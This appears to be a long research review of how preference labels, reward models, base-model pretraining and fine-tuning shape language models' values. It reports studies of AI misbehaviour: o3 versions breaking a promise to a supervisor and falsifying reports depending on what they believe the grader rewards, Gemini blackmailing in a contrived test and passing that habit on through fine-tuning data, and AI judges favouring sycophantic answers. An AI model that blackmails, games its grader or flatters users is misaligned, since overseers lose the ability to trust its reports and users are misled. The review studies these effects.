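High average agreement on chat is weak evidence of agreement on harder judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals, so no judge could gain by favouring its own text over another model's. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart.

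Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. So strong general performance doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

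Some of the errors followed a pattern. The researchers' rubric instructed judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but models given the same rubric often did. When both proposals had the same question, the models' written reasons relied on it in 42% of cases. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs with different questions and 60% right overall. If both figures come from the same runs, it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Removing the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, but that is only about three pairs.

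Showing the models examples of the researchers' choices helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues found that models often used the examples to look for simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Adding more expert labels to a judge's prompt therefore may not teach it the experts' standards.

The human result also needs qualification. Before discussion, researchers agreed with others only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements while the models could not. An author replied that a fairer conclusion would be that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which is little time to form a considered opinion.

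Models do much better when they can use results to correct their mistakes. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 experts eight open-ended AI research tasks and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The models could run an experiment and try another if it failed. A model judging preference pairs gets no such feedback, so its success at research is a poor guide to how well it would label proposals.

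### What written principles leave to the judge

With human feedback, the values that guide a model are implicit in thousands of separate choices. Anthropic argues that written principles make those values easier to understand and adjust. A critic can object to a sentence in a constitution, and a developer can change it and generate new labels without hiring anyone. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses, instead has a model extract principles from existing human labels.

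Public principles also allow people outside the company to contribute. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on it matched one trained on Anthropic's principles on language and mathematics tests, and showed less social bias. However, the researchers removed some statements, merged others and reworded the remaining statements as instructions for a judge, which was an Anthropic model.

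*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that designers' own preferences enter through the principles they choose. The AI judge's dispositions also affect the labels wherever a principle's wording is open to interpretation. For example, "choose the answer that best respects the user's relationships" could support lending money to a sister, because she is family, or refusing, because debt strains families. The judge's interpretation determines which of these the labels teach.

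In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values, then asked three models from different developers whether answers to them complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The three models agreed only moderately (Fleiss's kappa of 0.42), although they were all given the same text. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so models probably agree more on ordinary requests.

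A developer can find such gaps in a constitution by giving several AI judges the same principles and the same pairs of responses. If the judges disagree about a pair, the principles don't determine the label, and replacing the judge would change what the model learns even if the constitution stayed the same. If they agree, the principles may be clear, or the judges may have picked up the same assumption in training. The developer can distinguish these explanations only by comparing the judges' labels with those of people who hold different views.

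## How labels and base models shape the reward model

A developer usually makes a reward model by training an existing language model on preference pairs. The reward model can learn a preference from the labels, sometimes in exaggerated form, but it can also inherit preferences from the original language model that no labeller expressed. Hiring different labellers might not remove these inherited preferences.

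*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them perfectly. Any systematic bias in the reward then comes from the labels, and a single statistic of labellers' choices determines whether the reward favours agreeing with the user. The choice of base model would make no difference in this case. Actual reward models learn from a limited number of pairs, and their scores don't match the labels as closely.

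### What HH-RLHF taught one reward model

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, built on the same 435-million-parameter base model. OpenAssistant trained one on three datasets of web research, summaries and instructions, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. Differences between their scores therefore give a good estimate of the effect of adding HH-RLHF.

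The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo mark all 321,600 conversations in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the values the dataset was meant to teach. The others, such as eloquence, were things a reward model might learn by accident. They then fitted a regression to each model's scores:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(t) + \varepsilon$$

Here *r*(*t*) is the score of conversation *t*, and *f<sub>k</sub>*(*t*) is 1 if the conversation has feature *k* and 0 if it doesn't. Each pair *i* has its own constant α<sub>*i*</sub>, so the regression compares two answers to the same prompt. The coefficient β<sub>*k*</sub>, which Revel and colleagues call the "feature imprint", is the difference in score associated with feature *k* when the other features are equal. It doesn't measure how a finished chatbot behaves.

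The table lists some of Revel and colleagues' coefficients next to the shares of preferred and rejected answers that had each feature. The later model's scores range from −8.5 to 6.2.

| Feature of the answer | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Points before HH-RLHF | Points after HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% | +0.79 | +1.08 |
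| Eloquent | 32.4% | 26.6% | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Refuses the request | 4.8% | 4.8% | −0.12 | +0.61 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.6% | 1.2% | +0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% | +0.23 | −0.38 |

The coefficients for harmlessness, helpfulness and privacy changed in the direction the labels favoured. For example, answers that broke someone's privacy were twice as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones, and training turned the reward model's bonus for them into a penalty. The coefficients for eloquence and coherence fell, although both were more common among the preferred answers. Eloquent and coherent answers are often helpful too, so the regression may have attributed their effect to helpfulness. The coefficient for refusals rose, but this doesn't show that labellers liked them, since refusals were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

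The marks are also uncertain. Two smaller language models repeated the marking on 1% of the data. They largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about harmlessness, but their marks for eloquence and sentiment sometimes had no correlation with GPT-4 Turbo's.

### When the scores contradict the labels

After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the dataset's 160,800 pairs. *SEAL*'s abstract links this figure to the parts of the dataset where an AI labeller disagreed with people, but the calculation covers every pair. The 26% consists of 18% that the model got wrong both before and after this training and 8% that it got wrong only afterwards. Overall agreement with the labels rose from 57% to 74%.

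Revel and colleagues call these failures "alignment resistance", but a reward model can also contradict a label because the label is wrong. If Anthropic's workers were right about 76% of the time, as their agreement with its researchers suggested, a reward model that always scored the better answer higher would still contradict about 24% of the labels. Label errors could therefore account for most of the 26%, though the similar percentages don't prove that the reward model contradicted the labels that were wrong.

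GPT-4 Turbo's scores give this explanation some support. The researchers used its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness to work out which answer it favoured, and found no preference in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the labellers on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Either the labels on those pairs were careless, or the models share a standard of helpfulness that differs from the labellers'.

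Small changes in wording also affected the scores. Revel and colleagues had another model rephrase 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the labels fell to 71%. Making a preferred answer sound less positive raised the odds of a new error by a little over 10%.

### Exaggerated preferences

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested such effects one at a time, covering length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should be similar in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

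Four reward models trained on Skywork, a collection of preference pairs, chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. The presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choice.

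Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer used a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. The researchers conclude that reward models can turn slight patterns in the labels into much stronger preferences, but the evidence differs by feature.

The reward models seem to have learned from the training labels to treat jargon as a sign of a good answer, rather than exaggerating the labellers' preference for it, because they chose jargon no more often than the labellers did. Labellers may have picked answers with technical terms because the writer knew the subject, but in the test the terms came without extra knowledge. The reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time, well above the rate in the training labels, but people in the test favoured lists about as strongly.

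Length and vagueness are better examples of exaggeration. Their relationship to winning was about the same in the training labels as in people's choices in the test, but the reward models favoured them far more. This comparison doesn't identify which labellers are responsible, because Skywork combines several datasets. The result for vagueness also depends on the researchers' taste, because three of them were the judges.

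AI judges had a different weakness, a preference for sycophancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time and the reward models slightly less often than people. A developer who replaces a reward model with an AI judge may therefore reduce one distortion but increase the bias toward sycophancy.

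### Correcting the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose correcting these preferences with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the original winner. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes along with a few hundred ordinary pairs. This small number of examples changed the scores considerably, as did reversing 1,000 Arena votes. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

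| Feature | How often the reward models chose it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clear. The reward models had not overvalued lists or sycophancy, so reducing their scores for these moved them away from people's preferences. The method also adds the feature only to losing answers, which teaches the reward model to penalise it instead of ignoring it. Adding the feature to some winning answers as well might prevent this.

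Overcorrection also occurs in leading reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. An older model did better when the right answer was padded to more than twice its normal length. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did worse with the padding and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

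Correcting for one feature can also move the problem to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length. Its answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

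Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction solved a problem or shifted it, because training leads the language model to write different answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction left scores on the benchmark RewardBench almost unchanged, but that benchmark also uses a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had worked. They recommend that developers also optimise a language model against the corrected reward and measure several features of what it then writes.

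### Values inherited from the base model

Even with perfectly corrected labels, the base model would still influence the reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to each possible answer.

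The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. With these, they scored words from two dictionaries that psychologists compiled, one with 263 words and the other with 2,040. The smaller dictionary covers agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

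Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was of medium size (Cohen's *d* of 0.40–0.43). The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so it can't be explained just by certain words getting high scores whatever the question. But both groups had, on average, more communion words than agency words among the ten highest-scoring words from their shared vocabulary: five versus none for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 versus 2.33 for Llama-based models.

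The models also differed on the larger dictionary, with Llama-based models ranking words about authority and fairness higher and Gemma-based models ranking words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the models were asked about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they could plausibly come from a general tendency to score those words high or low.

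### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues then found the same difference in the language models themselves. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B differed in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion nouns, both in their instruction-trained versions and in their pretrained versions, which had not yet had any preference training.

The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward, because the formula with which DPO compares a trained model to its reference model works for any two models. If *p* is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and *q* the probability that Llama gives to it, the score is

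$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The factor ½(*p* + *q*) prevents words that both models are very unlikely to produce from dominating the results. For example, a word with probabilities of 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−12</sup> has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score close to zero, while a word with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 has a log ratio of 1.6 and a weighted score of 0.48. On the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

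### How much preference data it takes

Comparing published reward models can't show whether their developers' data or methods caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. The pairs came from either Skywork or subsets of a larger collection, Unified Feedback. They then measured the gap between the models on the question about the greatest thing ever, and repeated the training with Qwen 2.5 3B.

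| Base models | Preference pairs | Gap between agency and communion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 from Skywork | Narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 from Unified Feedback | Shrank with more data, and took roughly 100,000 pairs to close |
| Qwen and Llama | 77,000 from Skywork | Did not narrow, and may have widened |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 from Unified Feedback | Did not close |

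Training on the Skywork labels brought the two models' scores closer together, but the scores stopped changing before the initially large gap closed. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". A large gap also remained between two published reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

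These results suggest that labellers are not the only source of a reward model's values. The same labels produced different values on different base models, so a reward model's preference for "love" over "freedom" is not evidence that its labellers shared it. To attribute a preference to the labels, researchers need to train the same base model on different datasets and different base models on the same dataset.

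A likely reason for the persistence is that ordinary preference pairs seldom contrast these values, so the reward model has to generalise from its existing associations with good answers. Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the earlier experiment with deliberately varied answers, in which training on consistent labels moved Llama models strongly towards the chosen value.

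It also limits their finding that the source of the data made little difference. They compared only two collections, in different amounts, and neither was designed to teach agency or communion. The result doesn't show that forum voters and doctors, for example, would produce the same reward model.

### How far the finding extends

One-word answers are a narrow test because a reward model's ranking of single words may not predict how it scores longer advice. Someone who asks whether to lend money to a sister, for example, wants several sentences that weigh family duty against independence. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, but those answers are still very short.

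The controlled runs used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters, so the figure of 100,000 pairs may not apply to larger models. The runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Training all the weights might move a reward model further from its base model. The runs measured only agency and communion, on a single question, and other values may need more or less data.

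An experiment on finished language models had a similar result. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of two base models (Llama and Qwen), two datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two training methods (DPO and PPO). They asked each model what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how the model weighed honesty against kindness. The base model seemed to affect this balance more than the dataset or training method did.

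The design probably understates the effect of the datasets. The PPO runs all used the same existing reward model to score answers, so the labels in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF could affect those runs only through the earlier fine-tuning on preferred answers.

In RLHF, a base model's values can also enter the trained model twice, through the reward model and through the reference model. Suppose both come from Gemma, the reference model is twice as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and the reward model scores "love" 0.2 points higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, so the trained model favours "love" by about 15 to 1. Developers have a practical reason to accept this. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF gave better results when the reward model and the language model shared a base.

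## How much of a dataset's values reaches the finished model

A reward model's scores can match, exaggerate or fail to reflect what labellers preferred, so they can't establish how the finished language model will behave. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed several models through training and found that their values changed most during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference optimisation. This suggests that preference data isn't the main source of a model's values.

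### Following a model's stance through training

The researchers turned PRISM's prompts into questions, kept those that call for a value judgement, and drew 50 from each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At regular points in training, the model answered each of the 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

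Averaging these probabilities over a topic gives the model's expected share *v*(*s*) of each stance *s*. The drift between two points in training, *t* and *t*′, is the change in that share:

$$M_s(t, t') = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

For example, if the neutral share rises from 30% to 68%, the drift is 0.38, or 38 percentage points.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed models' stances quickly. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 3B on WildChat, the neutral share of its responses on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. When they fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The other base models, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters, followed the same general pattern.

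The training answers probably explain the difference. In WildChat, where GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, 72.3% of the conversations on these topics were neutral, and most of a sample of the neutral ones were refusals. In Alpaca, whose answers came from an older OpenAI model, 67% were supportive. Neither dataset's builders set out to teach political views, but the fine-tuned models seem to have learned to respond like whichever model wrote their examples.

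Some of the early change may come from a pretrained model learning to answer questions instead of continuing text, but that can't explain why two datasets moved the same base model in different directions.

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on about 61,000 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. SimPO's loss is

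$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where |*y*| is an answer's length and γ is a target margin. The push on the model weakens once the preferred answer leads by more than that margin. The researchers conclude that preference optimisation on these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift".

### Testing the value gap

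Their explanation is that the two answers in an ordinary preference pair express nearly the same values. They measured this value gap as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities. An answer that is 70% supportive, 20% neutral and 10% opposed is 0.14 away from one that is 60% supportive, 30% neutral and 10% opposed. Answers that clearly take opposite sides are up to 1.41 apart. Most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF had a small gap and differed mainly in style.

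To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with large gaps. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one in favour of a value and one against it. They then made two versions of the data, one with the supportive answer always labelled as preferred and one with the opposing answer always preferred.

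The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat. The paper doesn't name the model behind its UltraFeedback figures, but the surrounding text suggests it is the same one.

| Topic | Preference pairs | What changed | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | UltraFeedback | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Abortion | Synthetic, support wins | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
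| Abortion | Synthetic, opposition wins | Opposition | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | UltraFeedback | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration | Synthetic, support wins | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Synthetic, opposition wins | Opposition | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate action | UltraFeedback | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate action | Synthetic, support wins | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
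| Climate action | Synthetic, opposition wins | Opposition | +4 | +57 | +2 |

The DPO results fit the explanation well. With the same settings, DPO barely changed support when trained on UltraFeedback, but changed stances by 44 to 90 points when trained on synthetic pairs with a clear contrast, even though there were less than a sixth as many of them. But the synthetic pairs also stay on the 11 topics, which UltraFeedback rarely covers. Training on the original answers to the same prompts would show how much of the effect comes from the contrast alone.

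PPO and SimPO fit less well. PPO moved the model further on UltraFeedback than on the synthetic pairs in most of these comparisons, and SimPO's changes in support were similar on immigration and climate. A rise of 20 or 27 points in support for climate action seems too large to call minimal. UltraFeedback may have taught the model to give fewer noncommittal answers, since the share of neutral answers fell on all three topics under every method.

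Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm changes how much of the preferred stance a model adopts. They attribute PPO's stability to the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and found that weakening this penalty (a smaller β) allowed larger shifts. But they used a β of 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, so in theory PPO should have shifted the model more. They also used a learning rate 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO, which may explain much of the difference between the algorithms.

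They also write that DPO only partly shifts a model towards a stance it initially disfavoured. On abortion, however, opposition rose by 90 points when the preference data favoured it, which was more than support rose when the data favoured support. The model had been overwhelmingly neutral on abortion, so it had little support to overcome.

PPO had much larger effects on models fine-tuned on Alpaca. When the preference data favored opposing answers, opposition rose by 42 points on climate action and 54 on economic and social policy. This may be because PPO can only reinforce answers the model writes itself, and a model that often takes sides may write more opposing answers than one that usually refuses. The paper reports identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, probably because of a copying error, so it's unclear which model these figures describe.

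### Gemini with and without the later stages

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for much larger models in 2026. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production versions. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task that offered a chance to cheat. The team also compared the models' replies to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

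The SFT-only models scored similarly to the production models throughout. The team concluded, to its surprise, that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together. It warned against extending this conclusion to other model families and noted that future versions of Gemini might differ.

The later stages changed Gemini's scores little on these tests, but preference labels could still have influenced the model. Developers often have an existing model write the answers for SFT. If that model has been through preference training, a new model can learn the labellers' preferences by imitating its answers, even without training on any preference pairs.

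### Why deleting examples often fails

In a follow-up, Google DeepMind found that the model that writes the SFT answers can pass on traits that are surprisingly hard to filter out. The team studied three habits of Gemini:

- expressing distress when a user repeatedly says it is wrong;
- doubting that the year is really 2026;
- resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

Olmo 3, an open model, did not show these behaviors after its own supervised fine-tuning, although it may have avoided blackmail only because it did not detect the opportunity.

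The team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts and varied which model wrote the answers. The fine-tuned model still blackmailed and doubted the date when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it largely stopped doing both when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Distress fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model wrote the answers.

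Changing the answers to a small group of prompts could change the model's behavior. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only these cases was enough to make the model doubt the date, and using Olmo's for only these cases was enough to prevent it. But deleting the cases from the Gemini data had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for blackmail, with 540 cases that involved role-play.

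The team suggests that the remaining answers may contain milder versions of the habit that no filter catches, or that the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is and behave accordingly. Subliminal learning is a less likely cause, because the two Gemini models started from different weights.

Google DeepMind's experiment suggests that replacing bad examples in a preference dataset works better than removing them. Reversing 1,000 Arena votes was this kind of replacement, and it made a reward model much safer. But Google DeepMind tested SFT answers, and deleting preference pairs may have a different effect.

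### When preference training undid some of SFT's work

Olmo 3 also provides the clearest evidence that SFT is not the only stage that matters. Sun, Conmy and Engels followed the 7-billion-parameter version through every stage of training in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. Their fuller account, *Where do LLM values come from* (2026), describes a test of 43,960 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. The researchers ranked the values by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results.

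The ranking changed substantially during the SFT that taught Olmo to follow instructions, and again during DPO. Values related to safety rose during SFT but fell during DPO, and they ranked low in the finished model. Reinforcement learning, which came after DPO, changed the ranking very little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

Preference training can make a model less safe even when the labels favour the safer answer. After supervised fine-tuning, Olmo's answers were safer than most of the answers in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Training on these pairs taught it to prefer a bad answer to a worse one, so its answers became more like the bad ones. A developer therefore has to compare the preferred answers with what the model already writes, as well as with the rejected answers.

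The model's existing values also affected how much the labels changed them. The researchers trained Olmo on 16,000 of its DPO pairs, then repeated the training with every label reversed. Both runs used the same answers, but the reversed labels, which favoured safety, changed the model's values more than the originals did. It was easier to strengthen Olmo's existing caution than to weaken it.

Sun and colleagues could also predict much of the change from the DPO data alone. They compared the model's internal activations on the preferred and rejected answers, then measured how closely the difference matched each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. However, many values in the test rise and fall with a general tendency to refuse, so some of this success may come from predicting that tendency.

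### Training on one value at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested what happens when preference data consistently favours one value. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or respecting a user's chosen approach. For 49 of these values, they found 4,000 preference pairs in which one answer clearly fitted the value better. The pairs came from public datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

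The researchers first gave four Olmo and Qwen base models a short course of SFT from which they had removed examples related to the 66 values. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of each model on each of the 49 values, and tested the copies on all 66. The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model follows a value in a share *a* of the relevant scenarios before training and *a*′ afterwards, the effect is

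$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the distance to 100%, so it scores 0.5. A model that goes from 40% to 20% scores −0.5.

The training consistently moved models towards the chosen value, and it also changed how they treated other values. Similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted these side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the best measure based on the models' internal activations. Developers who predict side effects by judging which values sound related will therefore often be wrong.

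These results are compatible with the small drifts in support that Bhatia and colleagues saw from DPO. Public preference datasets contain pairs that contrast values, but those pairs are scattered among many others and may favour opposite sides. Liu and colleagues gathered the pairs that bear on one value and relabelled them to favour the same side. They also started from models that had learned little about the tested values from SFT. Their experiment shows how much a model can learn from the existing answers when the labels are consistent, which is usually more than it learns with the original labels.

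*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) found that training models on positive values had the unwelcome side effect of making them more validating and sycophantic.

Which values are trained together may also affect how well they persist. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation and had the model continue. Models were more likely to return to their trained values when those values had similar internal representations (a rank correlation of 0.43). This correlation is moderate and comes from one base model, so it gives only weak guidance on which values to combine.

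### National traits in neutral conversations

If training on one value can change others, national differences in how labellers rate responses on everyday topics might also affect a model's responses on political ones. In a small informal experiment, two researchers used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on PRISM ratings from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. Each copy received about 600 pairs, all from conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects.

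None of the four models reliably matched its own country's answers to international opinion surveys better than it matched other countries' answers. The models differed slightly in style. For example, the American model used more colons and the British model used more question marks. But a classifier could tell those two apart only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing.

This is very weak evidence either way. Only three of 22 style features differed reliably between the American and British versions, and chance alone would produce about one such difference. The participants also wrote their own prompts, so a real difference might come from what they asked rather than which answers they liked. And 600 pairs may be too few to shift a model's opinions, especially on subjects the pairs don't mention. The experiment gives no reason to think that models pick up national opinions from preferences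 on neutral topics, but a larger study could still find a small effect.

### Learning values or learning to please the grader

A change in behaviour, which has so far counted as a change in the values a model expresses, might instead mean that the model has learned to work out what earns a high score and supply it. Suppose labellers reward advice that puts family first. One model might come to favour family duty, while another learns to guess what its grader wants. Both would give the same advice about lending money to a sister until something suggested that the grader's preferences had changed.

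Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards behaviour *f* while the company's leadership wants the opposite, and the other copy's documents reversed this. If *R* is how often a model shows the behaviour, its tendency to side with the grader is

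$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{leadership wants } f)$$

where logit *R* = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). A positive value means that the model follows the grader more than the leadership. The documents describe what each side wants and not how AI models behave, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour from them.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

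| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, so a developer who saw only the 9% might wrongly conclude that training had made it honest. The same pattern appeared in a test about falsifying reports. On 14 coding tasks, later versions also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on details such as quotation marks, though the trend was weaker on some tasks. Their choices between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

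The result suggests a risk with preference data but doesn't demonstrate it, because Højmark and colleagues studied training that focused on capabilities, using documents that described an automatic grader for code. A model trained mainly on human preferences might learn different habits, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. But a reward model is also a grader, and comparing a finished model's answers with the labels can't show whether the model has adopted the labellers' values or only learned to predict what they prefer. The difference would matter most when the model predicts that its answers won't be graded.

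### Style, refusal, agreement and political stance

Preference data probably affects style most reliably. Almost every pair differs in length, layout or tone, so even a general dataset contains thousands of comparisons involving these features. Changing the reward can also alter the finished model's style. For example, a length penalty shortened a Llama model's answers.

SFT can establish a habit of refusing that later training preserves or weakens, so the results for Gemini and Olmo need not conflict. Gemini's scores changed little in later stages, while Olmo's DPO data taught it to comply more often. The two developers used different data, so neither result establishes a general rule about which stage determines how often a model refuses.

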